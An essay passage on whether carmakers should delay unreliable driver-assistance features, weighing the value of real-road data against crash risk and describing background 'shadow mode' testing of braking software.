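A manufacturer can delay a feature that is not yet reliable enough. The case for waiting is strongest when early release has no clear benefit. Partial automation is an example, since IIHS's data still show no safety benefit from it, according to the institute's Jessica Jermakian in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*. Drivers lose some comfort when an unreliable convenience feature is delayed, but people can die if a manufacturer holds back an effective emergency brake because of its flaws.

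People outside the car, such as the driver behind, have a further reason to prefer waiting. Unlike the owner, they did not choose to buy a car that brakes for shadows, and they cannot switch the feature off.

The usual reply is that the technology improves through use on real roads, and this is a serious argument because failures are rare. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours. A company with 20 test cars, each driven 40 hours a week, would need about two and a half years to record 100 failures. If 100,000 owners each used the system for an hour a day, there would be 100 failures every day. Some problems, such as a power cut across a city, may never occur during testing.

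But those 100 failures a day help only if the company learns of them and acts. If one in 10,000 failures causes a crash, a company that fixes the fault within a month can expect about 0.3 crashes, and one that takes a year can expect between three and four. Companies have a mixed record on how quickly they respond. Tesla released updates to reduce unneeded braking within weeks of the surge in complaints in early 2022. In 2026, NHTSA was still asking Daimler to explain braking in trucks built as early as 2017.

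Companies can also collect much of the same data without letting the software act. A car can run a new braking program in the background while the driver or the old program controls the brakes. Each time the new program would have braked and the driver carried on safely, the company has found a probable false alarm. This method works well for finding errors in what the car detects, but it shows much less about how drivers respond, because a program that never acts doesn't make anyone inattentive, confused or annoyed. To learn about drivers' responses, a company has to let people use the feature, and it can start with a few drivers who know they are in a test.
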